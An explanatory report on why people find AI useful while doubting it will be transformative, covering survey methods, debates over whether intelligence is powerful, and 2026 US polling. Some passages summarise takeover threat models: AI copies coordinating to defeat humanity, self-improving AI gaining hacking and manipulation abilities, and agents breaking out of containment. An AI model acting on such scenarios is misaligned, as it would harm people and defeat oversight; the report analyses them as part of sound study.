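# Why people can find AI useful without believing that intelligence is powerful: surveys, forecasts and experiments on AI risk perception

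## Usefulness, power and danger as three separate beliefs

Pollsters, economists and psychologists repeatedly find that many people consider artificial intelligence (AI) helpful and many worry about it, but far fewer expect it to change the world as much as farming or electricity did. To explain this pattern, we need to separate three beliefs that people often mix together in everyday talk: that AI is useful, that it is or could become powerful, and that it is dangerous.

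The manager of an insurance company's claims department might use a chatbot all day to draft letters and summarize files. The manager might expect it to make the department a few percent more productive over the next three years, which is roughly what business executives forecast when economists survey them. The same manager might still think superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) is an absurd idea.

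The manager has not been inconsistent so far, because "absurd" could mean two different things. The manager may think nobody will ever build such a machine, which is a forecast about engineering. Or the manager may think somebody might build one but that it would not matter much, since claims would still wait on police reports, courts and customers who are hard to reach. Only the second view denies that intelligence is powerful.

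### Holding one belief without the others

The first belief is that AI is useful, meaning that it helps with tasks or makes money. The second is that intelligence is powerful, meaning that systems much more intelligent than people could reshape the economy or science, or change who controls the world. The dispute over this second belief is about how much intelligence can achieve by itself. The third is that AI is dangerous, meaning that it could cause severe harm, up to human extinction.

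A person can find AI very useful and still see only a limited gain from it. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. The rest of the job (choosing what to prove, understanding the result, writing it up clearly) has not sped up nearly as much. Dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome, where a faster plane would not shorten the trip by much because the traveler still has to get to the airport. Dynomight thinks mathematics will eventually be reorganized around proofs that are easy to produce, but a reader who saw only the 50% figure could reasonably conclude that AI is useful within limits.

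People can fear AI without having an opinion about superintelligence. They may be afraid of scammers with good software. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the more serious example of widespread surveillance, which might permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent. Whether it does depends more on politics than on technology. This would be a grave harm, but in the article it counts as far less transformative than an industrial revolution.

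People can believe AI will be powerful even before they have a useful system to point to. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was already planning around AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, as Muehlhauser recalls in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. It gave such AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

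Someone who believes that intelligence is powerful may or may not believe that AI is dangerous. One person might expect AI to cure most diseases and trust engineers to keep it under control. Another might see danger in that power, a view closer to that of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that skeptics of twenty years ago promised to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and solved famous mathematical problems. He writes that both have now happened and that the skeptics keep finding something new to wait for.

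People can use the same evidence to support all three beliefs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists took the chart as a sign that human-level AI is near, worriers took it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives changed their business strategy in response. The chart doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover.

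### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

This report uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that matches skilled people at most non-physical work, though there is no agreed definition. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do any task that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and adds that people now often use the term as shorthand for all kinds of highly capable AI. The paper proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and comparing its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.

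Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human abilities are not general, so "general" cannot mean matching them. Two surveys on when AGI will arrive may therefore be about different machines, and the definition used in the question matters as much as the date respondents give.

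Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, a definition that goes back to Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the term from AGI and superintelligence, which describe what a system can do rather than its effect on the world. People who believe that intelligence is powerful think superintelligence would probably be transformative, while people who reject that belief think superintelligence could arrive without transforming society.

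Muehlhauser found that most people who encounter the definition of transformative AI take it to mean something much smaller. They have heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The shift that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Electricity belongs to the second, so a respondent who calls AI "as big as electricity" may expect a great deal from it, but still less than Karnofsky had in mind.

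### What a pollster would have to ask

Usefulness is the easiest of the three beliefs to measure, because a pollster can ask whether people use AI, what they use it for, and whether it saves them time or money. In *Americans and AI 2026*, written for the US polling organization Pew Research Center, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 49% of American adults use AI chatbots. They also asked users whether chatbots help or hurt their productivity.

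Survey questions about danger need slightly more care. A good question names the harm, gives a date, and separates harm that people do with AI from harm that AI systems do while nobody controls them. Without that last distinction, someone who fears scammers and someone who fears extinction would give the same answer.

Belief about power is the hardest of the three to ask about, because it concerns AI that does not exist yet. The question would have to be roughly: "Suppose that by 2045 companies have built AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Over the following twenty years, would life change hardly at all, or about as much as it did with the smartphone, with electricity, or with the industrial revolution?" The answer is a conditional forecast, which predicts what would happen if a stated scenario came true.

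The condition matters because people can give the same forecast for different reasons. Suppose two people are asked for the chance that AI transforms the world by 2065, and neither expects anything less than superintelligence to do it. The first thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in time and a 90% chance of transforming the world if it does. The second puts those chances at 90% and 10%. Both answer 9%, but the first is convinced that intelligence is powerful and doubts that engineers will build superintelligence in time, while the second expects them to succeed and doubts that intelligence does much. Without the condition, we can't distinguish these two people by their answers, or work out which kind of skeptic the manager is.

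Most polls don't measure whether people believe intelligence is powerful. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether AI's impact on society over the next twenty years will be positive or negative, which measures the direction of the impact but not its size. A person who expects enormous benefits and enormous harms can choose "equally positive and negative", and so can a person who expects a little of each. Pollsters probably leave out the question about power partly because it is harder to answer. People can report their own habits and worries without preparation, but a question about power needs a definition, a hypothetical and a standard of comparison, and many respondents will never have thought about it.

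### Samples, weights and people who say yes

The results of any survey depend on who answers it. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. Pew recruits its panel this way, offline and at random. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom signed up through online ads in return for rewards.

With a probability sample, one can calculate a margin of error, which is how far the result is likely to be from the population's true figure because of chance in who was picked. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Pew's survey had 5,119 respondents, so the margin for its 49% is roughly 1.4 percentage points, and somewhat more after weighting. Weighting means counting some people more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If young adults are 20% of the country but 10%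 of the sample, each of them counts double. The margin doesn't account for misunderstood questions or false answers, and the formula has no sound basis for opt-in panels, where nobody knows the chances of selection.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports the results of a questionnaire given in 2021 to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 people in all. Weighting does not reliably close the gap in accuracy, according to a list of studies that the polling firm Langer Research (2026) compiled.

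One reason is that some volunteers don't try to answer accurately. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents trap questions. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Before any screening, 7% answered yes to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% of people in probability panels who did something similar in an earlier Pew study. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the 7% to 1%, so careful screening can correct much of this particular problem in opt-in polls.

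Sincere people also have a milder form of agreement bias, the habit of saying yes whatever the question. It distorts estimates of rare beliefs the most. Suppose 7% of a sample says yes to everything and only 3% of the rest hold some belief. The poll will show about 10%, more than three times the truth. If 60% of the rest hold the belief, the poll will show 63%, which is close to the truth. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* deals with rare beliefs, which researchers often measure by asking people whether they agree with a single statement. In a well-known opt-in poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, a startling share of young Americans seemed to deny the Holocaust. Pew repeated the question with a probability sample and found very few who did, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*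 recounts. This is a reason to be suspicious when a small minority endorses an extreme claim about AI in an opt-in poll, but agreement bias can't explain a large majority. Asking people to choose between two opposed statements, instead of whether they agree with one, removes much of the problem.

Wording can also change the answers of honest and attentive people. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question or message is worded, with the facts unchanged. For example, "a 5% chance of disaster" and "a 95% chance that all goes well" describe the same odds but may get different reactions. Langer Research lists framing, question order and surrounding context among the things that distort surveys. Changing a question, or who is asked it, also makes comparisons over time harder. Before 2026, Pew asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard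 of chatbots, so the growth in use is hard to measure exactly.

Finally, salience is how much an issue matters to people when they rank it against others or vote. A poll that asks how concerned people are about AI doesn't make them choose between issues. Someone can sincerely answer "very concerned" and still name prices, health care or crime as the country's most important problem, so such a poll is a poor guide to what people will demand of politicians.

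### What the public is judging in late 2026

The AI that people now have opinions about is much stronger than it was a year ago, but its abilities are uneven. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for some 160 years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts it among dozens of open problems that AI has solved or helped to solve within a few months, and by early December the general press was asking what was left for mathematicians, as in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that bear on AI research itself are also getting harder to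 measure. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes it possible to train models on them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work is messier than any benchmark. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam still calls today's systems impressive, and is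 disputing how soon superintelligence will come. A person could accept all of Naam's numbers and still think that superintelligence, once built, would change nearly everything.

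## The argument that intelligence is powerful and the reasons for rejecting it

People who expect superintelligence to change nearly everything usually start from the fact that humans dominate other animals. *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this case. Five million years ago, predators had claws and their prey had shells, horns and venom, while the ancestors of humans had soft, weak fingers. Nobody judging by bodies alone would have expected their descendants to work metal, edit DNA or walk on the Moon. Humans did these things because brains can find indirect routes to a goal, such as heating rock to get metal and then using the metal to cut other rock.

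Yudkowsky thinks people miss this because the word "intelligence" makes them picture book learning, like a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. So they object that success also takes charisma, or that intelligence is no match for a gun. But charisma comes from the brain too, and people invented guns. In this broad sense, intelligence covers persuasion and planning as much as mathematics. There is a risk in defining it so broadly, since if every human success counts as intelligence, then intelligence is powerful by definition. To reach a conclusion about machines, the argument needs several separate steps:

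1. Humans dominate other animals because of what their brains can do, which includes cooperating and passing on knowledge.
2. Human brains are not the most capable minds that physics allows. Evolution had to fit them inside a skull and run them on about 20 watts.
3. Engineers will be able to build machines with the same abilities, copy them, and run them much faster than a brain runs.
4. Such machines, or the people who control them, could gain an advantage over everyone else like the one humans have over animals.

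Someone who rejects only the third step doubts the engineers, and may still agree that intelligence is powerful.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the last two steps in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI that improves itself by doing AI research and gains what he calls "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking, manipulating people, making money and inventing weapons.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, that human-level AI would be enough to defeat humanity. Training a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer would take far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more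 than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies would work together against humanity, and asks only whether they would win. People can believe that intelligence is powerful without assuming this, because so many extra skilled workers would change the economy even if they were perfectly obedient. The number of copies is uncertain because it depends on how much more computing power training takes than running, and a system that has to reason at length about each task takes more to run, which would reduce the number.

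### Bodies, culture and institutions

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, rejected this argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered the essay claim by claim in "A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion" (2017).

Chollet holds that a mind works only as part of a larger system of body, surroundings, other people and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild don't learn to speak. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing, speaking a language of perhaps 5,000 words, and would have achieved little by modern standards.

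The prehistoric genius is a serious problem for the argument that human dominance shows the power of intelligence. Brains have changed little in 10,000 years, so the difference between a stone ax and a Moon rocket must come from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees also have surroundings and companions, yet humans became much smarter than chimpanzees. It takes a certain kind of brain to accumulate a culture. Unlike the prehistoric genius, an AI can learn from everything civilization has written down, and engineers can copy what it has learned, while every human child starts from scratch. Culture explains much of human power, but machines can train on the written part, so unwritten culture, such as a technician's feel for an experiment or the trust between two business partners, is a greater obstacle to them.

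Chollet also denies that intelligence can be general, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). This gives one half before any tosses and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Laplace's rule ends up close to the truth for any coin with a fixed bias, whereas a rule that always answers 73% works for only one particular coin. A person is even more general, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. None of this would help in a universe of pure noise, but the real universe has patterns. Chollet's observation that each AI system does one narrow thing was fair in 2017, but today a single chatbot can translate, write software and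 work on research mathematics.

Chollet argues that if intelligence brought power, the people with the highest IQs would run the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), so evolution could hardly favor it. Complex abilities therefore tend to be universal in a species, and we can learn little from differences between people about how far minds could differ. Similarly, the limits of the smartest chimpanzee don't show that rockets are impossible. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about it. These points defeat Chollet's inference, but they don't establish that intelligence brings power. Go has fixed rules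 and a clear winner, so a machine far better than any human at Go might still have trouble with a task that lacks them, such as getting a bill through parliament.

Others put more weight on institutions. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, describe intelligence as social and relational, and think the mainstream vision of AI wrongly treats it as autonomous. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy", and call it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. But where an idea came from doesn't tell us whether it is true. Yudkowsky's evidence that groups of people think inefficiently is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. However, a chess position is simple enough for one person to keep in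 mind, unlike a national health service.

### Bottlenecks

Even a mind that had absorbed all of human culture would have to wait for cells to grow and for factories that take years to build. A standard formula shows how much such delays matter. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which speeding up nine tenths of a process by any amount makes the whole at most ten times faster.

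A tenfold speedup would still be large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that advanced AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. By the formula, this can happen only if more than nine-tenths of the work can be sped up. If only half of it can be, the century's worth of progress takes at least fifty years. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might speed up AI development only 50 times, which implies that about 2% of the work can't be sped up. So people who seem to disagree about whether intelligence is powerful may disagree about this percentage, which nobody has measured and which surely differs between fields. The 2025 forecast allows for such differences, with the fastest progress in fields like mathematics, where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation.

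Yudkowsky's main answer is that the percentage isn't fixed, because smart agents look for ways around whatever is slowing them down. Yudkowsky writes that this is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. A better chemist, for instance, might need fewer experiments. It is harder to see how intelligence gets around human opposition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists labor opposition, regulation and movements for a pause among the things that could slow the transformation, whatever the technology can do.

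Slow institutions can also be a reason for concern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that laws and democratic procedures lag so far behind that political elites gain a temporary burst of power and use it to capture institutions. Someone who accepts every bottleneck on the list could therefore become more afraid of AI.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, mainly attacks the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In Bostrom's account, as Thorstad sets it out, the speed of improvement is

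rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of improvement takes. Once an AI does its own design work, optimization power grows with its intelligence, and the pattern of growth depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that effort is proportional to intelligence *I*, and that recalcitrance grows as *I* to the power *k*. Then *I* increases at a rate proportional to *I* divided by *I* to the power *k*, which is *I* to the power 1 − *k*. If *k* is zero, growth is exponential. If *k* is below zero, so that improvements get easier, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. If *k* is 1,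 growth is linear, and if *k* is above 1, growth keeps slowing down.

Thorstad expects improvements to get harder because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that clever AI researchers would face the same decline, since the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

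The semiconductor example also supports the argument that intelligence is powerful. Chip capacity kept doubling roughly every two years over those 43 years, about a three-million-fold gain, because companies kept hiring more researchers and spending more money. Humans can't go on doing that forever, but Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would supply the kind of researchers that companies run out of.

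Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. A 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best. How much this matters depends on the units. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, where every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad's argument is stronger for weather prediction, because nobody gains much from a slightly more accurate forecast.

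Yudkowsky agrees that this is the right question. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the central issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more a mind improves when it uses its gains to improve itself further. Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns is that the brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years although larger brains need more energy, which suggests that each increase was worth the extra energy. The evidence on both sides is indirect. Thorstad concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion, and that seems right for the most extreme versions, such as takeoff within days. But Thorstad explicitly sets aside weaker claims about AI's economic effects as contentious but worth taking seriously. Someone could accept all of Thorstad's arguments and still expect AI to bring about a new industrial revolution.

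### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) focus on what happens after engineers build a capable system. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organizations. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they describe a future in which more and more human work consists of controlling it. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

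Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains why self-improvement wouldn't change this. Many of the limits on what an AI system can do come from laws, contracts and habits outside the system, and an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see how much the delay costs, and a smarter computer would not have fixed that.

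Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so they don't use "normal" to mean "minor", though readers often take it that way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes their view as saying that AI's effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost a tautology: benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, so society has time to influence them.

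One reply is that people may give up control voluntarily. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and possibly to give it control over robots and weapons. If a company that lets AI decide within seconds keeps beating its rivals, they will be under pressure to drop the rule that a human must sign off. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that the historical comparison fails. When machines replaced muscles, people moved on to work that needed brains, and it isn't clear what they would move on to once machines do that too. Intelligence could also change who controls the world even if AI remained an obedient tool forever, because one government might have much better tools than all the others. Power would still belong to whoever deploys the tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

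By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research organization called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organizational change will set the pace of the transformation. They chart people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the potential seriously, while defenders of existing professions and rules take only the bottlenecks seriously. STABL aims to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

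Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a skeptic answers that discovering drugs was never the slow part, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptic about the trials, then ask how to make drug testing faster, for example by doing more of it on computers. This treats the delay as something people can choose to reduce, and narrows the disagreement with Yudkowsky to who would reduce it and how quickly.

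The team has also started to pay more attention to AI that automates AI research, and now tests for it. The 2025 guide said it barely discussed such automation because external limits would hold anyway, though a footnote conceded that the guide was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In the first experiments, AI agents wrote research papers on open-ended questions, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models.

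### Software with a misleading name

Some people in business hold a blunter version of this position, that AI is software and "intelligence" is a misleading name for it. After their essay came out, Narayanan and Kapoor spoke with many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries, and found that most of their own view was already shared by these people, who had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. People who seek out an essay's writers are not a representative sample, though. To the insurance manager from the previous section, AI is software with a price, an error rate and a vendor to call when it breaks, and asking whether it could take over the world seems like a confusion caused by the name.

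There is a decent case for dropping the word "intelligence". Chess engines, translation programs and protein-folding systems have all been called "artificial intelligence", and the shared name makes separate products look like one flexible mind. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers dispute the concepts of intelligence and generality. The word can also hide a weak step in an argument, as when the philosopher David Chalmers slipped from one ability to another in defending the intelligence explosion. He pointed out that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Talk of superintelligence also has commercial motives. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out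 that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it, and argues that they draw attention away from present problems such as the displacement of workers.

Motives are a good reason to check a claim carefully, but they can't make it false. The argument from human dominance does not depend on the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky notes that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and says anyone who dislikes calling this an intelligence gap can "call it what you like". The four steps still follow one another if "intelligence" is replaced with "the ability to find ways of reaching goals". Without the word, though, advocates have to say which abilities they mean and show that machines have them.

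The manager's view fits everything the manager has seen. The chatbot speeds up the drafting of letters, but the police reports still take just as long to arrive. This is good evidence about today's tools in the claims department as it now runs, but weak evidence about a machine that could redesign the department.

### Predictions that could separate the two sides

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes human tools, and that advances in AI will often improve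 the human side as well. That reply makes the prediction harder to refute, and a fair test would have to fix in advance which tools the human team may use.

They also expected 2027 to look much like 2025. As support, they cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026. By their account, his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but most of his predictions about its effects on society were not. This is only one forecaster, but his record is what one would expect if AI's effects on society don't always follow from its abilities.

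The recent wave of mathematical proofs is consistent with both views. In 2007 Yudkowsky listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, next to cures for cancer and aging, among promises that sound absurd when somebody makes them all at once. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, has now proved it. But people who believe in bottlenecks would also expect mathematics to move first, because it needs no patients or permits. Medicine needs both, so it would be a better test. New treatments reaching patients several times faster under the same rules would count against the bottleneck view. If AI systems do most of the research for ten years and the flow of treatments barely changes, the forecast of a century of progress in a decade will have failed.

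Surveys could show which kind of doubt people have. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view, because their view is about AI's effects and not its abilities. A pollster could interview the same people before and after a major AI result. People who doubt that engineers will build superintelligence should then think it more likely to arrive, while those who doubt that it would matter should not change their forecast of what would happen if it did. The pollster could also ask half the sample to imagine that governments had already sped up approvals and trials. If this raises their expectations sharply, they were doubting institutions, and if it changes nothing, they probably doubt that intelligence can do very much.

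## What surveys of the public say about using AI and expecting harm from it

The main American polls of 2026 did not separate these two kinds of doubt. Pollsters asked simpler questions, such as whether people use AI, whether they expect good or harm from it, and what the government should do. Americans use AI more than they did a year or two ago, but they don't expect more good from it. The polls below cover only the United States, so they don't show what people in other countries think.

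### More use, no more optimism

In a February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of adults said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though part of the rise could be due to a change in the question. About a quarter use them every day. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, this means about six in ten users find them helpful for productivity.

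Only 16% of the same people expected AI's impact on society over the next twenty years to be positive, while 40% expected it to be negative and 31% chose "equally positive and negative". Even if all of the 16% were among the 30% who say chatbots make them more productive, that would leave 14% of adults who find AI useful for themselves without expecting it to be good for society. The true share is probably higher, because some of the optimists don't use chatbots.

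The share of people who report using AI depends heavily on the question's wording. In the same weeks, 63% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they had used AI at some point, but only 23% said they used it regularly. When the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center asked how often people had "used or interacted with" AI in the past month, 83% said at least once.

The better evidence of change over time comes from a pollster that repeated its own questions. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 1,397 adults, reached by dialing random phone numbers between March 19 and 23. Since April 2025, the share who had used AI to research a topic had risen from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI tools had fallen from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose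 from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%, which could be chance. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so some of the new pessimists may previously have had no opinion. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

NBC News got similar answers when it interviewed 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March. According to The Washington Times (2026), 34% thought the benefits of AI outweigh the costs and 57% thought the opposite. The share of optimists is twice what Gottfried and colleagues found, probably because their survey also offered "equally good and bad", which many people who would otherwise choose "more good" seem to prefer.

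The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a probability panel, with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, of whom 1,241 took part in both. The share expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country over ten years was 17% in the first round and 18% in the second, while the share expecting a negative impact fell from 42% to 39%. Neither change is large enough to mean much. The share who reported using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The drop was largest among people under 30, from 25% to 14%, so students on summer vacation may explain part of it, but near-daily use fell in every age group. The rise in use that Quinnipiac measured over a year is real but may not be steady from month to month.

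### Heavy users and young adults

The Annenberg survey also compares opinions by how often people use AI. "Heavy" users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and "light" users a few times or less. The table gives the percentage of each group who expect a positive impact over ten years, followed by the percentage who expect a negative one. The medical question was asked in the first round and the others in the second.

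| Expected impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States overall | 9 / 54 | 14 / 40 | 29 / 29 |
| Medical research | 31 / 27 | 52 / 17 | 72 / 10 |
| Education and skills | 14 / 49 | 23 / 42 | 44 / 31 |
| Jobs | 7 / 58 | 10 / 59 | 16 / 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 6 / 68 | 6 / 69 | 7 / 69 |

Heavy users are much more hopeful than non-users about medicine and education, but they answer almost identically on privacy and are just as likely to expect harm to jobs. They are evenly divided about AI's effect on the country as a whole. The survey doesn't show whether using AI makes people more hopeful or whether hopeful people use it more, but many people use AI frequently and still expect it to do harm. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) similarly reports that in August half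 of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who use it daily.

People who say they know a lot about AI are more likely to be very concerned about it, and also more likely to be excited about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they know "a great deal" were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they know "hardly anything". The shares who were very or somewhat excited were 44% and 12%.

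Young adults fit this pattern badly, because they are more likely than older people to have used AI but also more likely to expect harm from it. YouGov (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 had used AI, compared with 52% of those 65 and over. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 48% of adults under 30 said AI would be bad for society, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. Polling by Gallup (2026) with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults. In that poll, according to Semafor, nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

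In Annenberg's second round, heavy use of AI was most common among people aged 30 to 49, at 46%, compared with 37% of those under 30 and 21% of those 65 and over. The under-30s use AI more than the oldest group and are also more pessimistic, even though more use goes with less pessimism in the sample as a whole. Something else about being young must outweigh whatever optimism goes with using AI.

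The gap between younger and older people depended on the harm. Among people under 30, 67% expected AI to be bad for the environment, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. The figures were 53% and 25% for household utility costs, and 69% and 50% for jobs. On privacy, the two groups were only eight points apart. Annenberg interviewed just over 200 people under 30 in each round, which gives a margin of error of nearly nine points for that group. The privacy gap could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gaps on the environment and utility costs could not. Older people were also more likely to say they weren't sure.

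### Which harms people have in mind

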